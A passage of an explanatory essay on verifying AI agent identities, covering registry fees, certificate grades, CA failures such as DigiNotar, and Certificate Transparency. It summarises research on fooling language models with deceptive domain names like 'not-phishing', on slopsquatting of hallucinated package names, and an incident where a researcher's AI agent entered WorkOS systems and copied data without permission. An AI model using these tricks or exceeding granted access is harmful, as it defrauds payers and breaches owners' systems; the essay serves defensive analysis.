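| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
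| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Empty registrations are not necessarily abusive. One account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred almost all of them to separate addresses. But on Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 48% of the agents, and more than half of the agents there never received a link to a registration file.

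The reviews are closer to what Friedman and Resnick described, because a reviewer's address is a nearly free name. A single review can also ruin an agent's simple average, because the contract accepts scores far outside any sensible range. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Charging each reviewer a few dollars would make faking reviews more expensive, but the comparison between blockchains gives little guidance on how much to charge. Faking a review costs about 13 times as much on Ethereum as on BNB Smart Chain, yet Ethereum had the larger share of fake reviewers. The cost is so low on all three blockchains that the difference probably doesn't matter to anyone.

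### What a fee does to honest users

Friedman and Resnick describe the basic difficulty with fees. Suppose a dollar matters 100 times less to some people than to others. A fee high enough to discourage the rich from cheating will keep the poor out altogether. A lower fee lets in more honest people, but also some rich cheats. The best compromise often excludes some newcomers and still fails to deter the wealthiest.

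Honest companies may register agents far more often than criminals do. Suppose Norfield runs 20 kinds of agent and updates each one every week. ANS requires a new registration for each version, so Norfield would need 1,040 a year. At $10 each, it would pay $10,400, while the impostor at norfield-payments.example would need one registration and pay $10. To discourage squatting, a register should charge for new hosts and let existing hosts register new versions for little or nothing.

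A charge based on volume would spare the student. ICANN's rule against domain tasting worked this way. It let registrars return enough names to cover ordinary mistakes and charged them for returns above that allowance. But ICANN knew which registrar had returned each name. On a blockchain, a squatter can spread 10,000 names across 10,000 addresses and keep each address within the allowance.

To prevent that kind of evasion, Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks that the applicant hasn't had one before, then signs a new public key without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The applicant can then use the key without revealing who they are. An agent register could give each such identifier its first five names free. The scheme works only if the intermediary can recognize a person who applies twice,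 and for companies it would also have to stop people from setting up a new company for each application.

A deposit that the holder forfeits for misconduct would cost honest users only the use of their money. But someone has to decide what counts as misconduct, which is why Friedman and Resnick see an advantage in plain fees. ENS returned its early deposits without judging holders' conduct, so squatters got theirs back.

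Under a self-assessed tax, each holder declares a price for its name, pays a yearly percentage of that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. At 5%, a speculator who wants $20,000 for norfield-agent.example would pay $1,000 a year to hold it, a far stronger deterrent than a $10 fee. But Norfield would have to sell its main address on the same terms. If it declared $100,000, an impostor could buy the name and collect two or three customers' payments before anyone noticed. Kalodner and colleagues similarly reject forced sales because they make it easy for an adversary to seize a name and they discourage honest holders from building on one. The tax might suit names that nobody uses for payments.

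### An experiment

None of this evidence comes from an experiment that varied the price at random, but an agent register could run one. The operator would list 3,000 companies and randomly assign each a price of $0, $10 or $100. Anyone else who registered a name containing a listed company's name, or a close misspelling of it, would pay the price assigned to that company. The company itself would register for free after proving its identity. Six months later, reviewers who did not know the prices would count each company's look-alike names and sort them into names for sale, names in honest use and names used to impersonate the company.

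Setting the price by company prevents a squatter who wants Norfield's name from getting it for less by opening a second account. Squatters with no particular target might still move to companies whose look-alike names are free, as some tasters seem to have moved to .mobi, which would exaggerate the fee's effect. The operator could check for this by charging $10 for every listed company's look-alikes under a second ending and comparing the totals. To measure the harm to honest users, it could also show ordinary applicants different prices at random and count how many give up.

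GoDaddy's register gained about 55,000 agents in three weeks in June, so finding enough applicants should not be hard. If the profit formula is right, a $10 fee would remove most of the names for sale but few of the impostors. If the impostors disappeared too, that would be a good reason to charge for every new agent name.

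## Is proof of control over a name enough?

A $10 fee probably won't stop an impostor from registering norfield-payments.example, so the customer's payment agent has to spot the fake for itself. Software usually relies on the certificate for this. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The certificate is valid, so whoever runs this server controls norfield-payments.example.
2. Whoever controls norfield-payments.example is Norfield.
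3. So it is safe to pay the $50,000.

Step 1 is usually right. It goes wrong if a CA issues a certificate to the wrong party or a thief takes over the domain, but an attacker needs neither because they can register a look-alike name for a few dollars. Step 2 is false here, because the registry gave the domain to the first applicant without asking who it was. Step 3 would need more support even if the first two were true, since the real Norfield could bill for paper it never delivered.

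### The padlock and the company name

Web browsers marked an encrypted connection with a padlock, and many users took it as a sign that the site was genuine. For *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues showed British participants a bank's login page and asked how comfortable they would feel logging in. Depending on the version of the page, 21% to 35% of those who explained their answers mentioned the padlock or another sign of encryption. But a phishing site can get a padlock as easily as a bank can. In June 2019 the FBI warned the public not to trust a website just because it showed one.

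CAs also sell certificates for which they check more than the domain. Certificate grades differ in rigor and price (Sophos News, 2019). Extended validation, the strictest grade, dates from 2007 and requires the applicant to be a real legal entity with a physical presence, according to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019).

| | Domain validation (DV) | Organization validation (OV) | Extended validation (EV) |
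|---|---|---|---|
| What the CA checks | The applicant controls the domain | Also that a named organization exists | Also its legal registration and place of business |
| What the certificate names | The domain | The domain and the organization | Also the place of incorporation and registration number |
| Typical wait | Seconds or minutes | Days | Days or weeks |
| Can the impostor get one? | Yes | Yes, by founding a company | Yes, by founding a company |

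The security researcher Ian Carroll tested the last cell of that table in 2017. The payments company Stripe is a Delaware corporation, and Carroll founded another "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got an EV certificate for it from Comodo CA. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes Carroll as saying that this took less than an hour of work and a wait of about 48 hours, and cost $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate. At the time, Safari displayed the company name in place of the web address (Willison, *Extended Validation is Broken*), so an attacker would not have needed a convincing domain.

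A cost of $177 is a weak deterrent. With the invented odds used earlier for invoice fraud, each look-alike name was worth $250 to the fraudster, who would still make a profit. But founding a company leaves paperwork, which may deter a careful criminal more than the fee.

CAs disagreed about how to handle the two companies named Stripe. DigiCert refused researchers' requests for certificates in the names of Stripe and Cloudflare because the well-known companies were already its customers and had not given permission. In *EV Certificates & DigiCert*, Rowley and Hollebeek (2018) concede that the researchers had met every requirement. They also concede that DigiCert's practice lets the first company to order a certificate block later applicants with the same name, which they call EV squatting, and that a rejected applicant can go to a competitor. Comodo CA (later renamed Sectigo), which had issued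 Carroll's certificate, revoked it in March 2018 under a rule against impersonation, then apologized because Carroll had not tried to deceive anyone (Sectigo, *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate*, 2018).

An agent register that checks company names will have the same problem, since the paper wholesaler and the plumbing firm may both be legally called Norfield. Revoking certificates only for deceptive use, as Comodo CA decided to do, is fairer to the plumber, but the CA can act only after the deception has begun, when the impostor may already have the $50,000.

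### The 2019 experiments

The company name could protect people only if they noticed when it was missing. To test whether they did, Thompson and colleagues at Google hid it from a random 1% of Chrome users for two weeks in January 2019 and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group had millions of users.

| On sites with EV certificates | Company name shown | Company name hidden |
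|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page load | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved credit cards used, per suggestion | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Site details opened, per page load | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and accidental clicks on a larger target may explain it. On one of the 20 most visited EV sites, users who didn't see the name made about four fewer visits each, but the other 19 showed no clear effect.

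The sites in this experiment were genuine and had their usual addresses, so users who continued made the right decision. The test simulates a fake site that matches the real one, including its address, except for the missing company name. As Thompson and colleagues acknowledge, a missing name might still prompt users to look again at a site with a strange address.

In a survey modeled on Carroll's trick, they also showed 1,242 people a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. Some of the pages had the right company name but the country code of Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt, and no more than 8% in any group noticed anything odd about it. One person who noticed the code wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

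Chrome 77 moved the company name out of the address bar later that year. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, accepts that no single study proves the display could never work, and relies on the research as a whole. It adds that the name took up space and was sometimes confusing.

### Software reads the field, but a model may not

Moving the organization's name on screen did not change the certificate, as Entrust (2019), which sells certificates, pointed out. Software can read the organization field on every connection without starting to overlook it. A payment agent could refuse to pay unless the certificate names Norfield with the right place of incorporation and registration number. A second Norfield founded in Kentucky would fail that test. Carroll called any method that ends up showing users a legal entity "fatally flawed", according to CyberScoop. That criticism is fair when people are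 shown two words on a screen, but much weaker when a program compares registration numbers.

The customer still has to get the number from somewhere reliable, such as the contract. The legal name may also be unfamiliar. The finance site mint.com had a certificate in the name of its owner, Intuit, so software looking for "Mint" would have rejected the real site. Few agent operators buy OV or EV certificates, so a rule requiring them would turn away most honest agents today.

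The comparison also has to happen in ordinary code. If an AI agent instead asks its language model whether an address looks right, the model is judging text written by the person who registered the address. *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) tested whether five models would raise an alert about made-up domains that imitated 64 brands, some of which included reassuring words. In Norfield's case, the test would compare norfeild-developer-test-not-phishing.example with norfeild-developer-test-not-archived.example, which has the same length and number of hyphens.

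Even when given the brand's official domain for comparison, Llama 3.3 70B flagged names with denials such as "not-phishing" 45.3 percentage points less often than the matched names. The phrase "not-impersonating" alone cut alerts by 92.2 points. Gemma 3 27B showed no difference in the same setup. Words like "official" and "verified" usually had little effect or led the models to raise more alerts. The five models have open weights and are not the strongest of 2026, and they judged the names without a web page or ownership record. A stronger model might ignore these words, but they have no effect on a program that compares the domain with the one on file.

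*MalURLBench* (2026) found that deceptive addresses had high success rates against 12 popular models. Its 61,845 attacks manipulate the parts of an address around the registered domain, which the domain's holder can fill with anything. Scammers also use this trick on people. Mohan gives the example of ftc.reportfraud.tech, a fraudulent address in which "ftc" is only a label added by the owner of reportfraud.tech.

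Registration records can help models identify a brand's domains, but the models still miss some. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, asked four models from Google and Anthropic whether particular domains belonged to 36 heavily impersonated brands. From memory, the models recognized only 8% to 26% of the brands' own domains, because they nearly always answered no. When they could look up registration records, they recognized roughly 67% to 80%. The best combination of model and tools wrongly accepted one outsider's domain out of 1,795.

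That last figure doesn't show whether a model would catch an impostor who lies in the registration record, because Mashood and Nabeel counted a domain as the brand's own if its registration named the brand's organization. A fraudster's domain would have counted as PayPal's if the fraudster had typed "PayPal" into that field. The lookup is useful for clearing honest domains, but the $50,000 decision needs evidence that an impostor can't enter themselves.

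### Did the agent choose the right name?

Suppose an employee tells the payment agent to pay Norfield, but the agent has no address on file. The language model may make up a plausible one, such as norfield-invoices.example, which nobody has registered. If an attacker predicts this and registers the name first, the attacker is its rightful holder, so domain validation, an ANS log entry and a two-way ENS link would all pass.

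Programmers install ready-made code, called packages, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either one for free, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Attackers can register those names and upload malicious code under them, a practice called slopsquatting.

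In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names in them against the live registries twice, at least 12 hours apart. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. An earlier study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in the new group, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones.

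The five models had 104 invented names in common. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but, by Churilov's counts, about 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker could therefore catch a large share of the mistakes by registering only about a hundred names. Churilov estimates that collecting such a list costs about $1,160 in model fees.

So far few people seem to have tried. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of the 104 shared names had been accidentally public for most of that time, yet people registered those names at the same rate as the unpublished ones, about 1%, though the comparison could have detected only a very large increase. At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries later removed.

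Models also invent web addresses. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, sent 439,138 prompts to four GPT and Llama models and found invented domains and GitHub accounts in the resulting code. An attacker who opens one of those accounts could also publish under its name in the MCP Registry. When Mashood and Nabeel asked models to list 50 domains that a brand owned, the most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 82% right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfect for some famous brands but made up addresses for companies with fewer domains, such as Fastly. Asking for exactly 50 domains encourages padding, so models might do better when asked about one supplier, but they might also do worse if that supplier is a regional paper wholesaler, which is far more obscure than Fastly.

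None of these studies measured how often an agent pays an invented address. Churilov notes that an agent that can look up names might avoid the mistake entirely. The safest rule is for the payment agent to take addresses only from the customer's records or a directory the customer trusts, and to ask a person when it finds no address there.

A register can also help by restricting which names outsiders can claim. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some spelling variants as the same name. Churilov sent it more than a hundred invented Python names in April, and its responses indicated that outsiders could register only 41 of them. The operator of an agent register could likewise ask popular models for the agent addresses of well-known companies and reserve any incorrect addresses they give. Norfield could also register the two or three addresses that models most often invent for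 it.

### Who answered for the agent at WorkOS?

The agent that broke into WorkOS never had to prove anything about itself. It first reached an internal sales tool on October 25, 2026, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The tool should not have been reachable from the internet, and it accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. On October 30 the agent copied data in bulk, including contact details and summaries of sales calls. Nothing limited how fast it could copy, and an employee noticed the heavy traffic only after the copying had ended.

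WorkOS reported in its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), that the intruder had used an AI-assisted framework for attacking computer systems. This did little to identify the owner, since the notice also linked to reports of criminals and other hostile groups using such agents. The agent belonged to a researcher who had been running security tests with a framework called ARTEX and who contacted WorkOS between November 3 and 5. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's request details and timestamps with the logs. WorkOS reports that the researcher has deleted the data and shared it with nobody, but its customers have to take the researcher's word for that.

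CircleID treats the case as a gap in accountability, while all four causes that WorkOS lists are ordinary security failures. A proper login would have kept the agent out no matter who owned it. A record of the agent's owner would not have stopped it, but would have let WorkOS call the owner on October 30.

| What the agent proves | WorkOS | The $50,000 invoice | What its owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
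| Control of a domain or key | A starting point, perhaps with a hidden registrant | The impostor passes | A lasting label that links its dealings |
| Legal identity | The researcher's name, if the scheme covers individuals | The impostor fails if the customer has Norfield's registration number | A legal name and often an address |
| Accountable entity | Whom to call | The impostor fails if the customer expects norfield.example | Who stands behind each agent |
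| Authority to act | A reason to refuse it: WorkOS had given no permission | The impostor fails, because Norfield never let it bill anyone | The agent's limits, but not necessarily its owner's name |

The WorkOS column assumes that the tool would have demanded the proof, which is unlikely of one that accepted a predictable credential.

Legal identity is awkward in this case because the responsible party was an individual. A rule requiring a Legal Entity Identifier or an OV certificate would have shut out the researcher.

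Proof of authority is what people most often confuse with proof of identity. Under ANS, an agent proves who it is with its certificate, while a separate token carries its user's permission, according to Courtney and colleagues. For the invoice, Norfield could sign a statement at the start of the contract naming the bank account to which its agents may request payment. If the customer saved the public key for checking the signature, a changed account number would fail the check even after a thief had taken over norfield.example.

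### What the proof costs in privacy

An EV certificate can include the address of the place of business, which for a one-person firm may be a home. CAs also record certificates in public logs that anyone can search, and Rowley and Hollebeek encourage companies to check them for misuse of their names. The ANS log similarly holds a permanent entry for every version of every agent, so a competitor could see how often Norfield updates its software. The privacy section of the ANS draft covers searches for agents, which it leaves to others, and a way to hide an agent's host name from people watching the network. It does not address what the log reveals.

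Many honest parties prefer not to be identified. Mashood and Nabeel found that Cloudflare, Discord and Pinterest hide their domain registration details behind a privacy service, so a payment agent can't treat a hidden registrant as a sign of fraud.

Proving authority can reveal the least about an agent's owner, because a permission can be valid without naming its holder, like a concert ticket. But if the agent proves its permission with the same key at every store, the stores can combine what they know about its owner. The agent could use a different key at each store, but then it would have no track record to show a new store.

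For a $50,000 invoice, Norfield loses little by proving its legal identity, since the customer will need Norfield's details for its own accounts anyway. Norfield can send the proof to that customer alone and keep it out of a public log.

That leaves agents whose owners want to stay private unless something goes wrong. An intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it to investigators, as a registrar would under DNSid's pseudonymous option. The intermediary would then be a target for thieves and for governments trying to identify a critic. It would also have to release names quickly. The WorkOS researcher came forward within three days of the first notice, and an intermediary that waited for a court order would probably have taken longer.

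## What happens when the party that vouches for a name fails?

A party that vouches for names can do more damage than an intermediary that leaks the owners' names it keeps, because it can vouch for the wrong holder. Certificate authorities have done this many times, and their record shows how such mistakes are discovered and who has had the power to act on them.

### Any trusted CA can vouch for any name

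Norfield buys the certificate for norfield.example from a careful CA, but this doesn't protect it from careless ones. Customers' software comes with a list of trusted CAs and normally accepts a certificate for any domain from any of them, so a thief who can't fool Norfield's CA can try the others.

The risk grows with the list. If software trusts m CAs, and each independently has a chance q of issuing a false certificate in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

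1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

If 100 certificate authorities (CAs) each had an independent 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 39%. These figures are invented, but each CA would look very reliable on its own, failing about once in 200 years.

The thief also has to direct customers to the wrong server, because a false certificate for norfield.example has no effect until somebody's software connects to a server that uses it. Someone who controls a network can redirect traffic this way, and someone did so in Iran in 2011.

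### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries. It sold website certificates, issued electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and supplied certificates for government services. The security company Fox-IT investigated its collapse. Fox-IT's early findings appeared within a week in Prins's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (2011), and the full account a year later in *Black Tulip* (2012), by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues.

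DigiNotar kept its CA servers in a heavily secured room, but an intruder could reach them over the network. On June 17, 2011, the intruder broke in through public web servers running outdated software, then took over machines in the office network. On July 1 the intruder used those machines to reach the CA servers. All eight belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak administrator password gave access to all of them.

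DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware module, but the intruder didn't need to copy them. Once an employee had activated a key with a smartcard, the module would sign whatever the CA software sent it. DigiNotar could not show when employees had activated keys. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that some servers had been signing lists of revoked certificates automatically, so their keys must have been active. The intruder first tried to forge a certificate on July 2 and succeeded on July 10.

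A routine test meant to compare new certificates with DigiNotar's office records had stopped working. After staff repaired it on July 19, it flagged certificates that matched no order. DigiNotar revoked 128 that day and about 200 more by July 27. It hired a security firm but didn't tell the browser makers. By the end of the month, its staff believed they had contained the intrusion.

DigiNotar, a certificate authority, missed a forged certificate that was valid for every address ending in google.com and whose serial number did not appear in its records. Browsers could ask an authority's server whether a certificate was still good, and under the standard the server normally answered "good" for any serial number it had no record of. DigiNotar's server therefore answered "good" whenever a browser checked the forged certificate.

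Those queries rose quickly from August 4 and came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Someone was intercepting traffic to Google in Iran, most likely by planting false addresses in internet providers' lookup servers. People who typed the correct web address reached the attacker's machine, and their browsers accepted its certificate. The attacker could read mail and collect passwords, and Prins warned that a stolen login cookie would let the attacker keep accessing a mailbox after the interception had ended.

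On August 28 a user in Iran reported on Google's support forum that Chrome had blocked Gmail. Chrome compared the certificates of Google's sites with a built-in record of what to expect, a practice called pinning. DigiNotar revoked the forged certificate the next evening, seven weeks after the first forgery.

Fox-IT counted 531 forged certificates, including some for Facebook, Skype and the CIA. Nobody could show that the list was complete, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the compromised servers and the intruder had altered them. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on September 3, and a director acting for the state took over the company. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and a court declared it bankrupt on September 20. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, DigiNotar's owner, VASCO, had claimed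 that the breach would have little material impact.

DigiNotar charged about a thousand euros for a certificate, Daniel Veditz noted in a comment under Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*, so cheap certificates weren't the problem.

### Comodo, and the cost of silence

That March, someone who left the same slogan in the attack code had attacked the CA Comodo (now Sectigo). The intruder took over the account of a partner company that approved certificate requests for Comodo. In about two hours, the intruder obtained nine certificates, for Google, Yahoo, Skype and others. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) reports that an internal check at Comodo found them almost immediately. Comodo revoked them and told Mozilla the next day, and there was no sign that anyone had used them in an attack. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) adds that new controls stopped another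 attempt on March 26.

Mozilla kept Comodo but removed DigiNotar, which had concealed its forged certificates for six weeks, including some for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody knew how many forged certificates existed, and attackers were using them. "The integrity of the SSL system cannot be maintained in secrecy," Mozilla wrote. In March, Mozilla had itself said nothing about the Comodo certificates until it had shipped a fix, a decision it later called wrong.

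Comodo's size probably helped it too. Mozilla recognized that advising users to distrust Comodo could break a significant part of the legitimate web. It also couldn't cut off only the hacked partner, because Comodo had issued the certificates directly from a root, the top-level certificate that browsers trust, rather than from a separate certificate for that partner. DigiNotar was small enough to drop, although Mozilla briefly spared the certificates DigiNotar had issued for the Dutch government, at the government's request. DigiNotar still had blameless customers two days before the bankruptcy ruling, and they all had to buy certificates elsewhere.

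### Most failures need no intruder

Since then, browsers have mostly removed CAs for careless work and broken promises. Symantec, once one of the largest CAs, let outside companies issue certificates through its systems and supervised them poorly. Google began investigating 127 doubtful certificates in January 2017 and came to suspect at least 30,000, a figure Symantec disputed. Chrome had withdrawn its trust in stages by October 2018, and Symantec sold the business to DigiCert.

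Entrust's case was also about conduct. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that November. *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust* quotes the Chrome team's explanation, which cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Shortly before the announcement, Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) had described persistent problems going back to 2020. Writing on Entrust's behalf in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) expressed disappointment but accepted that the company's own incidents had led to the decision.

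| Case | Cause | Who noticed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo, 2011 | Intrusion at a partner | Comodo, almost at once | Browsers kept it |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Intrusion, then concealment | A Gmail user, after seven weeks | Removal and bankruptcy |
| Symantec, 2017–2018 | Careless checking, partly by partners | Google and outside researchers | Removal in stages |
| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated breaches and unkept promises | Browser makers | Chrome refused new certificates |
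| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | The same | Browser makers | Chrome refused new certificates |
| Fina, 2024–2025 | Careless testing | A reader of the public logs, after about 18 months | Revocation of the certificates |
| Firmaprofesional, 2026 | Broke a rule on how to organize its certificates | Chrome | Chrome set a cut-off, and the CA chose to leave |

Chrome has also raised its standard for CAs, which must now offer users more value than the risk they bring. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), Google judged that Chunghwa Telecom, of Taiwan, and Netlock, of Hungary, no longer did. Chrome also requires CAs to issue website certificates from roots that serve no other purpose. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, had not done so in the 2026 case, which involved no false certificate. Chrome announced that it would refuse certificates Firmaprofesional issued after September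 30, according to an incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2026). DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* describes the removal of three DigiCert roots on July 1 under the same rule.

### A log that anyone can check

The main fix after DigiNotar was Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has required new website certificates to come with proof of logging. Each log is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one root hash remains. ANS uses the same structure.

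A toy version is small enough to check by hand. In place of a real hash function, it combines two numbers a and b into the remainder of 7a + 3b after division by 101. A log with eight certificates might look like this:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Certificates | 12, 45, 83, 27, 64, 5, 91, 38 |
| Pairs | 17, 56, 59, 44 |
| Groups of four | 85, 40 |
| Root | 8 |

The log's operator signs the root, 8. Norfield's certificate is the sixth, with hash 5. To prove that it is in the log, the operator supplies three more hashes: 64, 44 and 85. A customer's software then does the following:

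1. It combines 64 and 5. This gives 448 + 15 = 463, and the remainder is 59.
2. It combines 59 and 44. This gives 413 + 132 = 545, and the remainder is 40.
3. It combines 85 and 40. This gives 595 + 120 = 715, and the remainder is 8.

The result matches the signed root, so the certificate is in the log. If a thief swapped in a certificate with hash 6, the steps would give 62, 61 and 71, and the proof would fail. The toy hash function has only 101 possible hashes, so anyone could cheat it, while the real function, SHA-256, has 2²⁵⁶.

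A similar check shows that the operator has only added to the log. When the log held the first four certificates, its root was 85. The operator supplies 40, the hash of the four new ones, and the customer combines 85 and 40 to get 8, the current root. If the operator had changed an old entry, combining 85 and 40 would not give the current root.

A valid proof shows only that a certificate is in the log. DigiNotar's forged Google certificate could have had one. Logging would still have let Google find the certificate in July, without waiting for a user in Iran to complain.

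### Someone has to read it

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until someone posted about them on a mailing list in September 2025. Cloudflare offers customers alerts about new certificates, but its own monitoring missed these, partly because it didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. The harm was limited because Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina, though Microsoft's software did.

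Cloudflare missed a false certificate for 18 months, so a regional paper wholesaler would probably miss one too, unless its registrar or web host watches the certificate logs and alerts it to anything odd.

When a CA fails, Norfield can ask it to revoke the certificate, but can't make customers' software stop trusting the CA. Browser makers can, and the logs let them do it gradually. Each log returns a signed timestamp when it receives a certificate. For Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, Chrome rejects certificates whose earliest timestamp falls after July 31, 2025, and continues to accept older ones until they expire. The date in the certificate would be an unreliable cut-off because the CA writes it. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had backdated certificates to evade a deadline. Using the log timestamps, browsers can drop a large CA without immediately breaking its customers'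 sites, which they could not do with Comodo in 2011.

The Chrome team also runs its own monitoring. In Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, it warns that if a CA being phased out breaks the rules in the meantime, Chrome may remove it sooner or limit the names it can vouch for.

### Three repairs that work earlier

The logs help after a CA has made a mistake. Other repairs try to prevent the mistake or limit the damage.

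Norfield can publish a CAA record in its domain's records, naming the only CA that may issue certificates for norfield.example. Since 2017, every public CA has had to check for this record before issuing. This reduces the weakest-link problem, because a thief who approaches a careless but honest CA should be refused. The record does not stop an intruder who controls a CA's signing software, as happened at DigiNotar.

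Checks from several locations help protect against route hijacking. A CA usually tests control of a domain by connecting to it over the internet. An attacker can tell neighboring networks to send it traffic meant for Norfield's address, and if the CA's traffic follows the false route, the attacker passes the test. In February 2022 thieves used this method to take about $1.9 million from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. CAs now have to repeat the test from several distant places and refuse the certificate if too many of the results disagree. A false route often reaches only part of the internet, and the attacker now needs it to reach most of the test locations at once. But the extra locations don't help if they all rely on the same bad source. In 2024 researchers bought the lapsed address of the old lookup server for .mobi, which some CAs still trusted for the contact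 details of domain holders.

The maximum lifetime of a certificate also fell from 398 to 200 days in March 2026, and will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days by March 2029, according to Machine Herald (2026), which credits The Register. A thief who steals a certificate's key halfway through its life could use it for about 199 days under the 398-day limit and 24 days under the 47-day limit. But the attack on Google's users in Iran began on August 4 and the revocation came 25 days later, so even a 47-day certificate could have covered all of it.

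| Repair | Would it have helped at DigiNotar? | Would it have helped with the 1.1.1.1 certificates? |
|---|---|---|
| Public logs | Yes, if browsers had refused unlogged certificates and Google had watched | Yes, much sooner if Cloudflare had been watching |
| CAA record | No, the intruder bypassed DigiNotar's checks | No, CAA covers domain names, not bare addresses |
| Checks from several locations | No, for the same reason | Only if Fina had run the checks at all |
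| Shorter lives | Barely | Somewhat, though Fina kept issuing new ones |
| Removal by browsers | Yes, but only after the harm | Chrome, Firefox and Safari had never included Fina |

None of these repairs would catch the certificate for norfield-payments.example, since the impostor really does control that domain.

### A false registration in ANS

ANS has copied the log design, so the same questions apply to it. Suppose an intruder breaks into a registration authority and, without Norfield's knowledge, registers version 1.0.1 of Norfield's invoicing agent with the intruder's own key. The log seals the entry, and the private CA issues an identity certificate for ans://v1.0.1.invoices.norfield.example.

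The intruder can't easily run a fake server at Norfield's address, because that also requires control of Norfield's domain records or of the traffic to them. But it can pose as Norfield's agent when it contacts others. Under the draft from Courtney and colleagues, the receiving server checks a caller's identity certificate against the private CA, and the intruder's certificate would pass. The server would catch the fraud if it also looked for the certificate's fingerprint in Norfield's domain records, but the draft reserves that check for high-assurance use.

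Monitoring services might notice, because they compare the log with live domain records, and Norfield's domain would have no record for version 1.0.1. Under the draft, they have up to 24 hours to detect a changed domain record, which is a long time for a payment agent. Norfield could check the log itself, but the six queries that every log must support all start from an agent's ID rather than a domain name. The registration authority assigns that ID, and Norfield would not know the ID of an agent it never registered. It would need to follow the stream of all new events or rely on someone who indexes them.

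A monitor that finds the mismatch can only report it to the registration authority. If the authority confirms the report, it first removes the agent from directories, which is reversible, before considering permanent revocation. This protects honest operators from malicious monitors. But if the intruder controls the registration authority, the reports go to the intruder.

An attacker could also harm Norfield through an honest registration authority. If a new operator passes the domain check for a host that already has a registration, the registration authority must revoke the old one, on the assumption that the domain has changed hands. The draft doesn't mention checks from several locations, so an attacker who hijacked the route to invoices.norfield.example for a few minutes might pass the check and get the real agent's registration revoked. Registration authorities should follow the CAs'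 rule and check from several locations before they revoke anything automatically.

### Who could expel a registration authority?

On the web, the CA/Browser Forum, a group of CAs and browser makers, agrees on rules such as the 47-day limit. The browser makers are the ones who expel CAs, because they ship the lists of trusted CAs. Courtney and colleagues expect a body like the Forum to govern several registration authorities one day, but leave its design to future work. Such a body could write rules, but it would still need members whose software could refuse a bad registration authority.

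For now, the ANS software kit installs the root certificate of the first registration authority's private CA. Later, it would fetch a bundle of roots from a central registry of approved registration authorities. Whoever maintains the kit and the bundle would therefore decide which registration authorities to trust, as browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust on the web. If the same company also ran the largest registration authority and that authority failed, the company would have to remove itself from the bundle. Payment networks and the makers of widely used agent software are better placed to keep their own lists of trusted registration authorities, since they could drop one without losing their own business.

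Adding registration authorities brings back the weakest-link problem. Norfield depends on a single company if there is only one authority, but if there are 50 in the bundle, any of them could register an agent at norfield.example by mistake. The draft has nothing like a CAA record, which would let Norfield name the authority it uses, but such a record would be easy to add.

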